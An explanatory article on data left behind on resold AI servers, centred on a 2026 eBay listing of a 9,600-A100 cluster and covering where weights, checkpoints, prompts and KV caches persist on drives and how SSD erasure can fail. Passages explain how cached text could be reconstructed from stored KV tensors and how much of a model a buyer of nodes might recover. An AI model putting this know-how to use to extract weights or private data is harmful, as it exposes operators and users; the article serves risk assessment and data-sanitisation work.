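# Data left on AI servers and accelerators sold second-hand

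## The second-hand market in AI servers and what is sold

Companies train and run large AI models on servers with accelerators, which are chips for the arithmetic neural networks need. Most accelerators are data-center graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia, such as the A100 (2020) and the H100 (2022). Each server in a cluster is called a node and typically holds eight accelerators along with ordinary processors, memory, drives and network cards. A large cluster links hundreds or thousands of nodes so they can work on one model together.

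A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and the model's design can run the model. During training, engineers periodically save copies of the model's state, called checkpoints. These usually include the optimizer's state (the training algorithm's running record of its recent adjustments) so that training can resume after a crash. Servers also handle training data, customers' prompts, and the keys and passwords that machines in a cluster use to authenticate to each other.

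Operators retire AI servers after some years, and many of the servers still work. Disposal firms collect them and erase, resell or recycle them, and brokers and online marketplaces sell them to new owners. Nobody has publicly reported recovering model weights from a resold server. The concern about leftover data is based on what engineers know about the individual parts and on how many parties handle them.

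Data centers usually sell working servers to free up electricity for newer ones. Each new generation of accelerators does more computing per watt, and a data center can draw only so much power. In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, Mihir Kshirsagar writes that a new chip could earn several times as much from every kilowatt that goes to an old one. At some point the old chip's output no longer pays for its power and cooling, even though the chip still works.

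### A cluster on eBay

In late October 2026 Core 4 Solutions, a reseller of IT equipment in Minnesota, offered an entire AI cluster on eBay for $59.7 million. Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* brought the listing to wide notice on 28 October. The cluster consisted of 300 identical racks, each with four compute nodes and three management nodes, for a total of 1,200 compute nodes and 900 management nodes. Each compute node had eight Nvidia A100 accelerators, two 64-core AMD EPYC "Rome" processors and 1 TB of main memory. Each management node had two EPYC processors and 192 GB of memory, according to TechRadar's *eBay lists a $60 million AI supercomputer with 9,600 Nvidia A100 GPUs*. In total, the cluster had 9,600 accelerators and 4,200 processors.

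Core 4 offered the item on ordinary eBay terms, with free ground delivery by FedEx or overnight delivery for $50. Clubic's *NVIDIA : un supercalculateur géant avec 9 600 GPU A100* adds that the seller accepted no returns. Eleven people were watching the item and one had put it in a shopping cart, but this doesn't prove that any of them intended to buy it.

Core 4 told prospective buyers that it had removed the system from a large-scale cloud environment and that the compute racks still ran, according to the Vietnamese news site Soha, which has the most detailed account of the offer. The name of the cloud operator is not public. The Russian report *Почти 10 000 ускорителей Nvidia, 4200 процессоров AMD* (2026) notes that it is also unclear how long the machines ran. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, so the cluster was at most about six years old.

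Core 4 closed the listing on 28 October, saying the item was no longer available. Mint reports that the asking price was "$59.7 million or best offer" and found no confirmation of a sale. Tom's Hardware valued the main components at roughly $28.1 million: $24 million for the accelerators, $3 million for the processors and $1.1 million for the memory. That estimate excludes racks, cooling, power and networking. The accelerators alone work out at $2,500 each, while the asking price for all the equipment works out at about $6,200 per accelerator.

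### What is in a node, and what it keeps without power

Some parts of a node lose their data when the power is off, and others keep it. Main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the machine has to refresh it many times a second. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the working memory inside an accelerator's package, works the same way. Flash memory traps its charge behind an insulator and holds it for years without power. Solid-state drives use flash, as do the small chips that store other components' firmware and settings.

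The table applies this to one of Core 4's compute nodes. The last three rows list parts that servers of this class normally have but the reports on the offer leave out.

| Part | In the Core 4 compute node | Keeps data without power? | What it could hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory (HBM) | 8 × 40 GB | No | Weights and prompts in use |
| Main memory (DDR4) | 1 TB | No | Weights, data and keys in use |
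| Processors | 2 × 64 cores | No | Fragments of current work |
| NVMe drives (fast solid-state drives attached directly to the server) | Slots listed | Yes | Weights, checkpoints, datasets, logs |
| Network cards | 8 Nvidia ConnectX-6 | Yes, a little | Firmware and settings |
| FPGA (a chip whose circuits the owner can reconfigure) | Listed | Usually, in flash beside the chip | The operator's circuit design |
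| Boot drive | Not reported | Yes | Operating system, logs, credentials |
| Baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer for remote administration | Not reported | Yes | Administrators' accounts, network settings, event logs |
| Trusted platform module (TPM), a chip that stores keys, and the board's firmware | Not reported | Yes | Keys and startup settings |

Volatile memory loses its contents quickly, though not instantly, once the power is off. After a node has spent weeks in a warehouse or a truck, the parts that could still hold data are those in the lower rows of the table.

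The type of slot does not always show whether the part in it stores data. Supermicro's datasheet *GPU SuperServer SYS-420GP-TNAR* lists support for up to 8 TB of Intel's Optane persistent memory in an eight-A100 server with Intel processors. Optane plugs into memory slots and keeps its contents when the power is off, so a technician who assumes that everything in a memory slot is blank could be wrong about that machine. (Core 4's nodes have AMD processors, which do not support Optane.) Network cards need similar care. A ConnectX-6 card stores little, but some operators instead fit a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor, operating system and storage.

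A rack also holds equipment besides its nodes, such as network switches. Core 4 Solutions advertises a smaller used cluster on its own site, and the parts list in that listing, *240x NVIDIA A100 80GB Liquid OCP Cluster*, includes 30 switches. Switches also keep their configuration in flash, often along with administrators' login details.

### Drives, or only places for drives

The data drives in Core 4's big lot had probably been removed before the racks went on sale, though the evidence doesn't quite settle it. Whether the drives were included matters more than anything else in the table. Soha reports that the seller listed slots for NVMe drives. TechRadar's specification includes no drives, though it is detailed enough to give the speed of the memory modules. Even one drive per compute node would have meant 1,200 drives with resale value, and a seller who itemizes memory and power supplies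 has little reason to leave them out. Core 4's listing for the smaller cluster also includes no drives, though it gives part numbers for the optical cables.

Two gaps remain. The first is the separate boot drives that servers often start from. The Supermicro datasheet above shows two slots for these in addition to six drive bays that open from the outside. These are small cards that usually sit on the main board, under the lid, so they may still be in a server whose bays are empty. The second gap is the 900 management nodes, whose storage nobody has described.

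Other sellers do ship drives. Procurri's *NVIDIA DGX A100 Servers available!* advertises a used DGX A100, Nvidia's own eight-accelerator server, with two 1.92 TB boot drives and eight 3.84 TB data drives. The data drives hold about 30 TB, about 48 times the accelerators' 640 GB of memory, so they have room for dozens of copies of any model that fits in that memory. A buyer would want to ask whether these are the original drives and who erased them.

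Drives removed from a server before its sale may be sold separately. *Core 4 Hardware Deals* (Core 4 Solutions, 2024), a post by a Core 4 employee on a hosting forum, advertised 125 used 12 TB hard disks at $95 each, with about 20,000 hours of use, or more than two years of continuous running. No evidence links those disks to an AI cluster. But Core 4 sells both bare drives and servers without drives, and the label on a bare drive doesn't show which machine it came from.

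A cluster of this size can also have thousands of drives to erase. The model and drive count of Core 4's nodes are unknown, but Supermicro's *GPU A+ Server AS -4124GO-NART+* describes a comparable machine, with eight A100s, two EPYCs and six drive bays as standard. For illustration, if each of the 1,200 compute nodes had once had six drives, the operator would have had 7,200 to account for, and missing one in a thousand would have left about seven unerased.

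### Who holds the machine on the way

A retired node typically goes from the operator to a disposal firm, then to a broker, and then through a marketplace to a new owner. At each step, whoever has the node has a chance to erase or read any data left on it.

The operator is in the best position to erase the data. Its staff know what ran on the server, have the logins, and can issue erase commands while the machine is still in its rack with power and cooling. Once the machine has left, the operator depends on a contract and whatever certificate it gets back.

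The disposal firm takes over at the loading dock. It may erase drives, shred them or pull them for separate sale, and it often shares the proceeds. exIT Technologies, for example, sells used A100s on its page *Buy Used A100 80G For less*, where customers also praise it for handling their disposals and for the check they received afterwards. A firm in both businesses earns more from a drive it can resell than from one it shreds. This gives it an incentive to resell drives but is not evidence of carelessness, and one of the quoted customers says exIT followed some strict policies exactly.

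Brokers such as Core 4 buy equipment or take it on for resale, test it, and sell it with or without a warranty. Testing involves switching the node on, so if a boot drive is still in place, the previous owner's system may start up.

A marketplace, by contrast, usually never handles the hardware. On eBay, for example, the seller keeps the racks while they are listed. Compute Exchange, which began by matching customers with rented GPU capacity, opened a marketplace for used and refurbished GPUs, mainly H100s and A100s, on 17 July 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026), buyers submit a request and the company matches them with suppliers it has qualified. It also helps with sourcing, logistics and the transaction, and claims to be neutral between the two sides. That description does not include erasure, which presumably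 stays with the supplier.

The new owner is the last to receive the machine and can keep it for as long as they like. Core 4 offered free delivery to an address in the United States. Export controls on the A100 would apply to a used chip as well as a new one if the buyer were elsewhere.

The number of intermediaries varies from sale to sale. In 2024 the US General Services Administration auctioned Cheyenne, a supercomputer for atmospheric and earth sciences that had run in Wyoming from January 2017 to December 2023. PC Gamer's *There's still time to bid on this decommissioned petaflop supercomputer* reports that the buyer had to move the racks out of the building and onto trucks with its own equipment. No disposal firm or broker handled the machine in between, so any erasing had to be finished before the movers arrived.

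Other sellers break machines up, which makes the parts hard to trace. TechRadar's *Mysterious 88-core AMD CPU surfaces on eBay* found processors for sale with core counts that AMD does not normally offer, none of them from a recognized distributor. The article's explanation, that a large cloud company had cleared out whole racks, is a plausible guess. A processor carries no customer data, but network cards and drives, which can, may be sold the same way.

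### How big the market is, and how long a server lasts

There is no reliable total for the second-hand trade in accelerators. Compute Exchange, which benefits when the market looks busy, says it has received requests for anything from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs, but these requests may not have led to sales. Core 4's 9,600 accelerators fall within that range.

Kshirsagar doubts that the market can be very deep. He was answering Nvidia, whose spokesperson had argued that old chips find new work, first in running finished models and then in general scientific computing, and so justify the five or six years over which companies write them off. Nvidia's data-center revenue exceeds $115 billion a year, he notes, and the buyers of older chips amount to a fraction of that. Anyone who buys a used H100 also needs power, cooling, networking and people who can run it, and the firms with all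 of these are largely the ones that are selling. He adds that rents had fallen. By his account an hour on an H100 went from over $8 at the peak to around $2.50, and the price firm Silicon Data had it at $2.10 on 17 December 2025, with the A100 at $1.35. He takes this to mean that rents cover running costs and little more. (Silicon Data's founder, Carmen Li, is also chief executive of Compute Exchange, so the sceptic's price data and the sellers' optimism come in part from the same person.)

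His point about running costs looks overstated for the A100, at least for electricity. Nvidia's eight-A100 server draws at most 6.5 kW, or about 0.8 kW per accelerator. At an assumed ten cents per kilowatt-hour, each accelerator uses about eight cents of electricity an hour and rents for $1.35. Cooling, buildings, staff and idle hours add to the bill, but they would have to total about $1.27 an hour to bring it up to the rent.

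Newer evidence also goes against Kshirsagar. CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, has signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* of August 2026. Its chief executive says that older chips now rent for as much as they did years ago, or more. CoreWeave has an interest in saying so, and its finance chief added that only a very limited share of the fleet was coming up for renewal, so the claim rests on few contracts. The article's physical argument is stronger because it does not depend on claims about prices. Data halls from the A100's time supply roughly 20 kW per rack and use air cooling, while Nvidia's current racks draw 120 to 140 kW and need liquid cooling. An operator cannot replace the older racks with current ones without rebuilding the hall, but Kshirsagar's trade-off assumes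 that it can.

Estimates of a server's working life range widely. An unnamed Google architect said in 2024 that data-center GPUs last one to three years. The investor Michael Burry has accused the large cloud companies of understating depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, while CoreWeave expects to still be using A100s nine years after their launch. The Cheyenne supercomputer, which had no GPUs, ran for almost seven years.

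Cheyenne is also a rare case with a final price. Tom's Hardware's *Multi-million dollar Cheyenne supercomputer auction ends with $480,085 bid* reports that it sold for $480,085 after 27 bidders competed. That is not much more than its 8,064 processors would have brought if sold individually at the going rate of around $50 each. A similar discount on Core 4's cluster would put its price closer to the $28.1 million for its parts than to the eBay price.

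### Old machines, recent data

The age of a server is a poor guide to the age of the data on it, because operators keep loading current work onto it until they take it out of service. If CoreWeave's A100s run to the end of their contract, chips from 2020 will be serving whatever models their customers use in 2029, and any drives in the same servers will hold files from that year.

Age does change what kind of data to expect. If Nvidia's spokesperson is right about where old chips go, a six-year-old node is less likely to have spent its last months training a leading company's newest model, and more likely to have spent them answering users' requests. It is therefore less likely to hold a recent checkpoint of a frontier model, and more likely to hold the weights of a model in commercial service and the prompts people sent it. Those models can be large. Eight A100s with 40 GB each have 320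 GB in total, enough for up to 160 billion weights at two bytes per weight, minus the space the computation needs. Larger models are split into shards across several nodes, so one node holds only part of the model.

The contents of a machine's drives stop changing after its last day of use, however long it waits for a buyer. Cheyenne stood idle for some months between shutdown and auction. The last job on the Core 4 racks could have ended a year or a week before the listing. The only date outsiders can establish is the A100's launch in 2020, which does not help determine when that job ended.

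## What training and serving leave on a server's drives

The data that a server's last jobs leave on its drives depends on which programs the operator ran and how it configured them. Disposal firms tend not to address this. *The AI Hardware Refresh Wave*, which Blankenship wrote for the disposal firm HOBI, says that AI training hardware "frequently" stores model weights, proprietary datasets and checkpoints on attached drives. It cites no source, and HOBI sells erasure services. The software manuals are better evidence, and they partly support the claim. Several common programs write weights and conversations to local drives, while others are designed to bypass them. Nobody has published figures on how many operators use each kind.

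Nvidia's specification for the DGX H100, the eight-H100 successor to the DGX A100, lists the same drives as the used DGX A100 that Procurri advertised. The two boot drives mirror each other, so someone who buys either one gets the operating system and everything else stored on the pair. The eight data drives, which Nvidia labels "data cache", form a single volume of about 30.7 TB. The server splits each large file across all eight, so someone who buys one data drive gets about an eighth of each large file, in fragments.

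The eight data drives are self-encrypting, but unless the operator has set a locking password, they decrypt their contents for anyone who plugs them in. Any files that a program wrote in plaintext are then readable.

### Weights copied for fast loading

Before a node can answer requests, it has to load the model's weights into its accelerators, and fetching them over a network can be slow. Nvidia's *Fast Model Weight Loading* gives the example of Kimi-K2.7-Code, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with one trillion parameters (weights). Two eight-H100 nodes took 76 minutes to load it from shared storage with default settings. Better settings cut this to about five minutes, but an operator who often restarts servers still has a reason to keep a copy nearby.

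Much of this copying happens without anyone deciding on it. Hugging Face runs the main website for published models, and its download software keeps every file it fetches. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* describes the folder layout, which other programs share, including vLLM and llama.cpp, two widely used programs for running models. The default location is a hidden folder in the user's home directory. On a DGX with ordinary settings this means the boot drives, which are easy to overlook. (Many clusters keep home directories on network storage, and then the cache goes there.)

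This cache would be easy for a finder to understand, because the folder names include the organization and the model, and the large files are in plaintext. Each large file is named with the SHA-256 hash of its contents, a fingerprint that changes if any bit changes, so anyone can check whether a recovered file is complete. The layout sets no expiry date for the files. Iowa State University's *Common Software Cache Cleaning Methods* tells researchers how to delete the folder by hand and points them to options for limiting its size.

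Cloud companies can also cache data automatically. CoreWeave (2025) launched a storage service for training code, checkpoints and weights that caches data on GPU nodes to shorten loading. According to CoreWeave's documentation, the service stores recently accessed objects on the local disks of both GPU and CPU nodes. A customer's weights can therefore end up on a drive the customer never copied them to, including one in a server without accelerators, which a disposal firm might not recognize as AI hardware.

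Other software keeps weights off the drives. SGLang, another serving program, can stream them straight from cloud storage. According to its *Loading Models from Object Storage*, it caches only the configuration and tokenizer files locally (the tokenizer splits text into word pieces). An Nvidia developer post describes ModelExpress, which copies weights from a node already running the model or, if there is none, streams them "without landing on disk". Nvidia reports that this cut the startup time for one large model from eight minutes to under two. Speed was the original reason to keep local copies, and that reason is weaker if loading over the network is now nearly as fast.

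Operators can store model weights encrypted if they choose a file format that supports it, such as the one described in vLLM's *Loading Models with CoreWeave's Tensorizer*.

### Training data

Training programs cache their data for the same reason. Hugging Face's datasets library converts data into its own table format and saves the result locally, in a separate folder from downloads. Hugging Face warns that the setting for moving the converted data does not affect raw files downloaded from the website. An operator who clears one folder can easily miss the other.

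The DGX H100 also comes with cachefilesd, a background program that keeps local copies of files the server reads from network folders. It works on folders that the administrator has mounted with caching switched on, and it deletes old files only when free space runs low, which can take a long time with 30 TB available. It copies any type of file read from those folders, so weights or source code could end up on the drives along with datasets.

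Nvidia's *Storage Architecture*, a guide to building large DGX clusters, says that a node should ideally cache data when it first reads it, using main memory first, with local drives also available. A frontier model's dataset may be too big for one node to keep. RAND (2024), an American research organization, repeats a rumor that GPT-4's training data exceeded 10 TB. A DGX's data drives could hold 10 TB, but a node in a large run needs only its share, which is about 8 GB if the data is split over 1,200 nodes.

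When a company fine-tunes an existing model, adapting it to its own purposes, the dataset may be only a few gigabytes of customer emails or medical notes. The job may run on a single node, which would then hold all of that data. RAND points out that developers often scrape or buy pretraining data, so much of it is not secret. A leak of fine-tuning data would usually do more harm to the people it describes than a leak of pretraining data.

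### Checkpoints on their way to shared storage

Engineers normally want checkpoints on shared storage, where they survive the failure of any one node, but a training job typically stops until the write finishes. Nvidia's *Storage Architecture* gives target write speeds of 30 to 250 GB per second for a cluster of four "scalable units" (about 128 nodes). At those speeds, writing a 12 TB checkpoint would halt the cluster for 48 seconds to almost seven minutes.

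Staging avoids most of the wait. Each node writes its shard of the checkpoint to its own drives, training resumes, and a background process uploads the files. With 128 nodes, each shard is about 94 GB, which eight drives writing a combined 20 GB per second (an assumed figure) can save in about five seconds. Nvidia's guide lists staging as a possible use for local drives. It is not publicly known whether the big labs do this.

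Staged checkpoints are unencrypted by default, because the standard save function in PyTorch, the most common training library, doesn't encrypt them. Deleting them is up to the training script, which usually follows a rule such as "keep the latest two". The rule runs when the script saves a new checkpoint, so the last checkpoints stay on the drive unless somebody adds a final cleanup. These come from the end of the run, when the model was at its best.

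In PyTorch's format for distributed checkpoints, one coordinating process writes a single index file that lists what each file contains. If every node saves to its own drives, only one node has the index. Someone who finds the files on any other node gets arrays of numbers without layer names, which are harder to interpret.

### Conversation state

When a language model reads a prompt, it computes two lists of numbers, a "key" and a "value", for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. It needs them again for each new token of the answer, so the server stores them in a KV cache. If the user sends a follow-up, the server can reuse the cache instead of rereading the conversation.

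The cache is far larger than the text. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, it takes up 131 KB per token (32 layers × 2,048 numbers × 2 bytes), and a token is about four characters. HBM fills up quickly, so serving software moves the cache for older conversations to main memory and sometimes to the drives.

LMCache's *Local storage*, the manual for an open-source add-on to vLLM, gives an example with this model, using a 15,376-token prompt taken from a software manual. The first word took 6.3 seconds to arrive on the first request and 0.15 seconds on the second, which used the cache on disk. By the arithmetic above, LMCache wrote about 2 GB of files to disk for roughly 70 KB of text.

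LMCache writes to disk only if the operator turns this on. It creates one file per chunk of tokens and deletes the least recently used chunks when it reaches its size limit. The example limit of 5 GB has room for about 38,000 tokens, so a node retired with a full cache would hold the last two or three prompts if they total about that length.

Mooncake is another open-source store for KV caches, and its disk option is also off by default. Mooncake's *SSD Offload* gives a default limit of 2 TB, enough for almost 17 million tokens at Llama 8B's rate. By default, Mooncake deletes nothing, and new writes fail when the space runs out, so a full node keeps its oldest conversations. With the standard storage format, the files also survive a restart by design, and the program scans them when it starts and makes them available again.

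Nvidia's serving framework, Dynamo, has four storage tiers: accelerator memory, main memory, local disk and object storage. Nvidia's *KVBM Configuration Reference* shows the disk tier as off until the operator gives it a size. Because writing wears out flash, Dynamo by default moves a block from main memory to disk only if its usage count is at least two, according to Nvidia's *KVBM Guide*. The count starts at one, doubles when a request reuses the block and falls with time. A question somebody asks once therefore tends to stay off the drives. Long conversations and documents that a user keeps coming back to are most likely to be written to disk, as are the standing instructions that all users of a product share. The settings these manuals list for the three programs include no encryption and no time limit for files on disk.

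A KV cache can reveal the text it was computed from to somebody who has the model's weights, even though, according to OpenAI's guide to prompt caching, it stores key and value tensors (arrays of numbers) and not the tokens themselves. In a model like Llama, a token's value numbers at the first layer depend only on which token it is, because nothing from the neighboring words has mixed in yet. One can compute those numbers for all 128,000 or so tokens in the vocabulary and look up each stored first-layer entry in the resulting list to identify its token. The weights of a published model are free to download, and those of a private model may be in another folder on the same drives.

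OpenAI encrypts the tensors. According to its data policy, they may sit in "GPU-local storage" on the machines that computed them and do not remain after 24 hours. Lockwood, a storage specialist who publishes notes on these systems, takes "GPU-local storage" to mean the node's own NVMe drives. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, describes moving tensors there when memory is full, which fits his reading. Microsoft does not mention encryption on its page about the feature, though its cloud may encrypt the drives underneath. For models newer than GPT-5.4, Microsoft makes 24-hour retention the default and offers no memory-only alternative.

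Whether a time limit protects the entries on a retired drive depends on how it is enforced. If a program on the node deletes old entries, a node that loses power at noon still has that morning's entries when it reaches the warehouse. If the entries are encrypted and the limit works by discarding a key held elsewhere, they become unreadable on schedule wherever the drive is. OpenAI has not published which method it uses. With either method, stopping traffic a day or more before shutdown would let the entries expire first.

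OpenRouter, which routes users' requests to many model providers, claims that most commercial serving setups move KV tensors to SSDs, but it gives no count. All three open-source tools leave the disk tier off unless an operator turns it on, so the claim is plausible for large commercial services but doubtful for a university's cluster.

### Container images, logs, crash dumps and swap

Some files come from the operating system and the tools around the model. These are smaller and mostly end up on the boot drives.

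| Leftover | What writes it | Plaintext by default? | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container images (programs packaged with everything they need to run) | Docker and similar tools, on first use | Yes | A cleanup command, or Kubernetes, a common cluster manager, once the drive is about 85% full |
| Logs | Serving programs, schedulers, the operating system | Yes | Rotation rules; Docker's standard log driver has no size limit unless the operator sets one |
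| Crash dumps | Linux, when a program or the system fails | Yes | Cleanup after some days or weeks, on some systems only |
| Swap (disk space that stands in for main memory) | Linux, when memory runs short | Yes | Later use overwrites it; an ordinary shutdown leaves it |

Of these, container images are the most likely to contain weights, because some teams pack a model into the image so it can start without a download. An image also contains the operator's own code, and sometimes passwords. Logs contain prompts if the operator has turned on request logging.

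A crash dump copies the failed program's main memory, which for a serving program can include prompts and KV data in transit. It does not include the accelerators' memory unless someone has enabled a separate Nvidia debugging option. Swap is the least worrying, because by default Kubernetes will not start on a node with swap enabled. Programs also usually lock the memory they use for transfers to the accelerators, which prevents Linux from swapping it out.

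### How much of a model one node holds

A one-trillion-parameter model takes about 1 TB at 8 bits per weight. The DGX H100's data volume could hold thirty copies of it, and each of the server's mirrored 1.92 TB boot drives could hold one. Kimi-K2.7-Code is smaller because its developer released it at about 4 bits per weight. Nvidia gives its size as 554 GiB, or 595 GB.

Kimi needs two nodes to run, and each loads about half the model into its accelerators, but each node's drives may hold all of it. vLLM's default loader opens every weight file and copies out the parts each accelerator needs, so if the operator keeps the weights locally, both nodes have the complete set. If the operator then forgets to wipe one node before selling it, the buyer could recover the whole model.

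Training checkpoints are larger, but each node in a cluster holds a much smaller piece. Training usually stores each parameter in 4 bytes, and the standard optimizer keeps two running averages per parameter, also 4 bytes each. That makes 12 bytes per parameter, or 12 TB for a trillion parameters. A cluster of 1,200 nodes, the size of the one Core 4 offered on eBay, would store 10 GB of that on each node.

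If a buyer takes 30 of the 1,200 nodes and nobody has erased anything, the data the buyer gets depends on how many copies of each shard the cluster kept. Some checkpointing software copies each shard to a second node in case the first one fails. Large runs also often train several identical copies of the model in parallel on different data. If every node saves its own state to restart quickly, all of those copies end up on disk. The last row of the table assumes 20 copies, each spread over 60 nodes.

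| Arrangement | Data per node | Share of the model on 30 random nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Serving, complete local copy on every node | 1 TB | 100% |
| Training, one copy of each shard | 10 GB | 2.5% |
| Training, each shard on two nodes | 20 GB | 4.9% |
| Training, 20 full copies of 60 shards | 200 GB | about 40% |

In the last case, each node has one of 60 different shards, so 30 nodes can hold at most half the model. They would hold half if they all came from the same group, which is possible when a broker sells neighboring racks. A buyer picking nodes at random would need around 240 of them for an even chance of getting all 60 shards.

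A 10 GB shard is so small next to 30 TB of storage that a careless script could leave thousands of old shards before space ran out. Most would be the same slice of the model saved at different dates. If the scheduler had moved jobs around between restarts, one node might have different slices, but they would come from different points in training and would not combine into a working model.

These figures assume no erasure, but serving nodes are still the bigger problem even if some drives are erased. If the operator cleaned 99 of every 100 serving nodes, a buyer of 30 would have about a 26% chance of getting at least one with a full copy. The same operator's training nodes would yield a shard or two at most.

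### What a partial, compressed or old copy is worth

According to RAND's report, a complete copy of a frontier model's weights is valuable because whoever has it doesn't need the money, data and know-how that training takes. The report cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND thinks one might even infer the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) from the structure of the weights. Running the model takes computing power, but a buyer of used AI servers already has some. Kimi would not fit in the accelerator memory of one 320 GB node like Core 4's, and two nodes would leave only 45 GB for everything else, so three is more realistic.

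A small part of a model can't run on its own, because each layer needs the output of the one before it. Big training runs commonly split every layer across many accelerators, so someone with 2.5% of the weights would have 2.5% of nearly every layer and no complete layer. Weights divided between layers would be more useful to a buyer. Researchers have removed many middle layers from open models without ruining them, so someone with 90% of a model in complete layers might be able to make up for the missing ones with extra training. Nobody has shown this with weights from resold servers, and a buyer of 30 nodes would rarely get close to 90%.

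A fragment of a model's weights reveals details such as the width of the layers and the number format. A shard with its index also shows the names and shapes of the model's parts, which reveal much of the architecture. This information would matter more to competitors than to criminals.

A thief loses very little if the stolen model is compressed. Companies quantize models (store the weights with fewer bits) to make them cheaper to serve, and customers pay to use the quantized versions. Kimi's developer published the 4-bit version. A serving copy lacks the optimizer's state, which matters for continuing the original training run but is not needed to use the model or to fine-tune it to stop refusing requests.

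A model loses commercial value as it ages, since few people will pay for last year's model when a better one is free to download. Age reduces the risk of misuse less, because an old model can still do whatever made it dangerous. It doesn't reduce the privacy risk, because a model fine-tuned on private records may repeat pieces of them years later.

Many copies of model weights are worth nothing to a thief. RAND notes that once a developer has published a model, there is no point in securing particular copies of it. The caches on rented GPU nodes probably hold many such models, though no one has counted them. The "model weights" that a disposal firm finds on a drive may be a file that anyone can download, so its customer should ask which model it was before worrying.

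### Shared storage

The full set of checkpoints and datasets is usually on separate storage servers, which have many drives and no accelerators. Lustre, a common file system for large clusters, divides its space into "storage targets", each normally a group of drives. In Nvidia's Kimi example, the file system had four targets, and the model consisted of 87 files of about 6.4 GiB each.

Lustre often puts each file on a single target by default. One target would then have about 22 complete files, or a quarter of the model in readable form. Nvidia recommends spreading every file over all the targets in 4 MiB pieces, for speed. Each target would still have a quarter of the model, but as every fourth piece of every file. If ten drives made up each target, one drive would have about 14 GiB of fragments, with no file names and no record of where they belong.

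A drive pulled from a storage server and sold alone is a poor source of weights, even if it is large. A used 12 TB disk like those Core 4 advertised could hold an entire trillion-parameter checkpoint, but a disk from a striped system would have thin slices of thousands of files. Text is easier to recover, because a 4 MiB piece of a dataset or log can contain hundreds of pages that need no reassembly.

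A storage server sold with its drives in their original slots is the worst case. The buyer can restart the file system or rebuild it from the drives, and may get years of checkpoints as well as the final weights. A small file system might fit in one chassis, but a large one is spread over many servers, which a broker could sell to different buyers.

The contents of a deleted file can also stay on a server's drives until something overwrites them or the drive clears the space. When Nvidia's engineers changed the layout of the Kimi files, Lustre wrote 555 GiB of new copies in about ten minutes and then switched to them. The old copies disappeared from the directory, but their contents could have remained on the drives.

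## Erasing solid-state drives, and how often it is not done

Deleted files can stay on a solid-state drive because flash memory must be erased before it can be rewritten. A drive writes one page at a time, usually a few kilobytes, but can erase only whole blocks of many pages. When a program changes part of a file, the drive's controller (a small processor inside the drive) writes the new version to an empty page and updates an internal map that links the addresses the server uses to physical pages. The old page keeps its contents until the controller needs room and erases the whole block.

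Deleting a file usually changes only the file system's records. The operating system can also send the drive a list of the addresses that are now free, with a command called TRIM, or deallocation on NVMe drives. Many Linux installations do this once a week. After that, a buyer who reads those addresses usually gets blank data, but the chips may still hold the old data.

Overwriting the whole drive removes more data but still misses some flash. The server can write only to the addresses the drive exposes, and a drive has more flash than addresses. A drive sold as 3.84 TB commonly contains 4 TiB of flash, about 14% more, which the controller uses as working space. In a DGX H100 with eight such data drives, that comes to roughly 4.5 TB that software cannot write to directly. Controllers also stop using blocks that start to produce errors. They copy the contents elsewhere, but the old data may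 stay in the retired block permanently.

### Reading the chips directly

Concern about flash drives dates mainly from 2011, when Wei, Grupp and colleagues tested twelve of them, including three USB drives, for *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*. They wrote a recognizable pattern to each drive, applied an erasing method, then took the drive apart and read the chips directly. Their reading equipment cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated that a simpler version would cost $200.

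Eight of the twelve drives supported the standard erase command for SATA drives, the common type before NVMe. One of these encrypted its contents, so the researchers could not tell from its chips whether the erase had worked. Four of the other seven erased everything. Two erased only the first sector unless their firmware had recently been reset, though they reported the failure. The last reported success but left all its data intact, and the researchers could still open its file system.

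Two full overwrites emptied most of the eight drives that did not encrypt their data, but one still had about 1 GB of old data after twenty passes. Methods for wiping single files did much worse. All 13 published procedures tested left data behind, between 4% and 75% of a file's contents on the SATA drives. An operator who uses a file-wiping tool to erase only a confidential checkpoint could easily leave part of it on the drive. A magnetic eraser strong enough for modern hard disks had no effect on the flash chips.

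Twelve drives are too few to estimate a failure rate, and none was an NVMe drive. But the experiment showed that a drive can report a successful erase without erasing anything.

Graeme Bell and Richard Boddington of Murdoch University in Australia, however, found in *Solid State Drives* (2010) that a drive had cleared nearly all its old data within minutes of a quick format, without any further command. They read the drive through its normal connector, as a buyer with a laptop would, so their test doesn't show what was left on the chips.

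Later drives are harder to test this way because many data-center drives encrypt everything they store, so reading the chips yields scrambled data whether or not the erase worked. Wei and colleagues already had this problem with some of their drives. If anyone has repeated their experiment on the NVMe drives used in AI servers, the result is not widely known.

### Clear, Purge and Destroy

Companies that dispose of drives usually refer to SP 800-88, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025 NIST replaced Revision 1, from 2014, with Revision 2, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* by Chandramouli and Hibbard. Hibbard works for Samsung Semiconductor, which makes drives.

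In their public draft of July 2025, Chandramouli and Hibbard defined sanitization as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort", and they set out three grades:

- **Clear** protects against simple recovery through the drive's normal connector. Overwriting every address the server can see is enough.
- **Purge** makes recovery infeasible even with the best laboratory techniques, and leaves the drive potentially reusable.
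- **Destroy** offers the same protection as Purge but leaves the drive unable to store data.

For a flash drive, the main difference between Clear and Purge is that Purge also covers the spare area and retired blocks. An owner of moderately sensitive data may choose Clear and accept the risk that a skilled person could recover some of it. Clear would be a poor choice for a drive that held an unreleased model, because the equipment for reading the chips is cheap.

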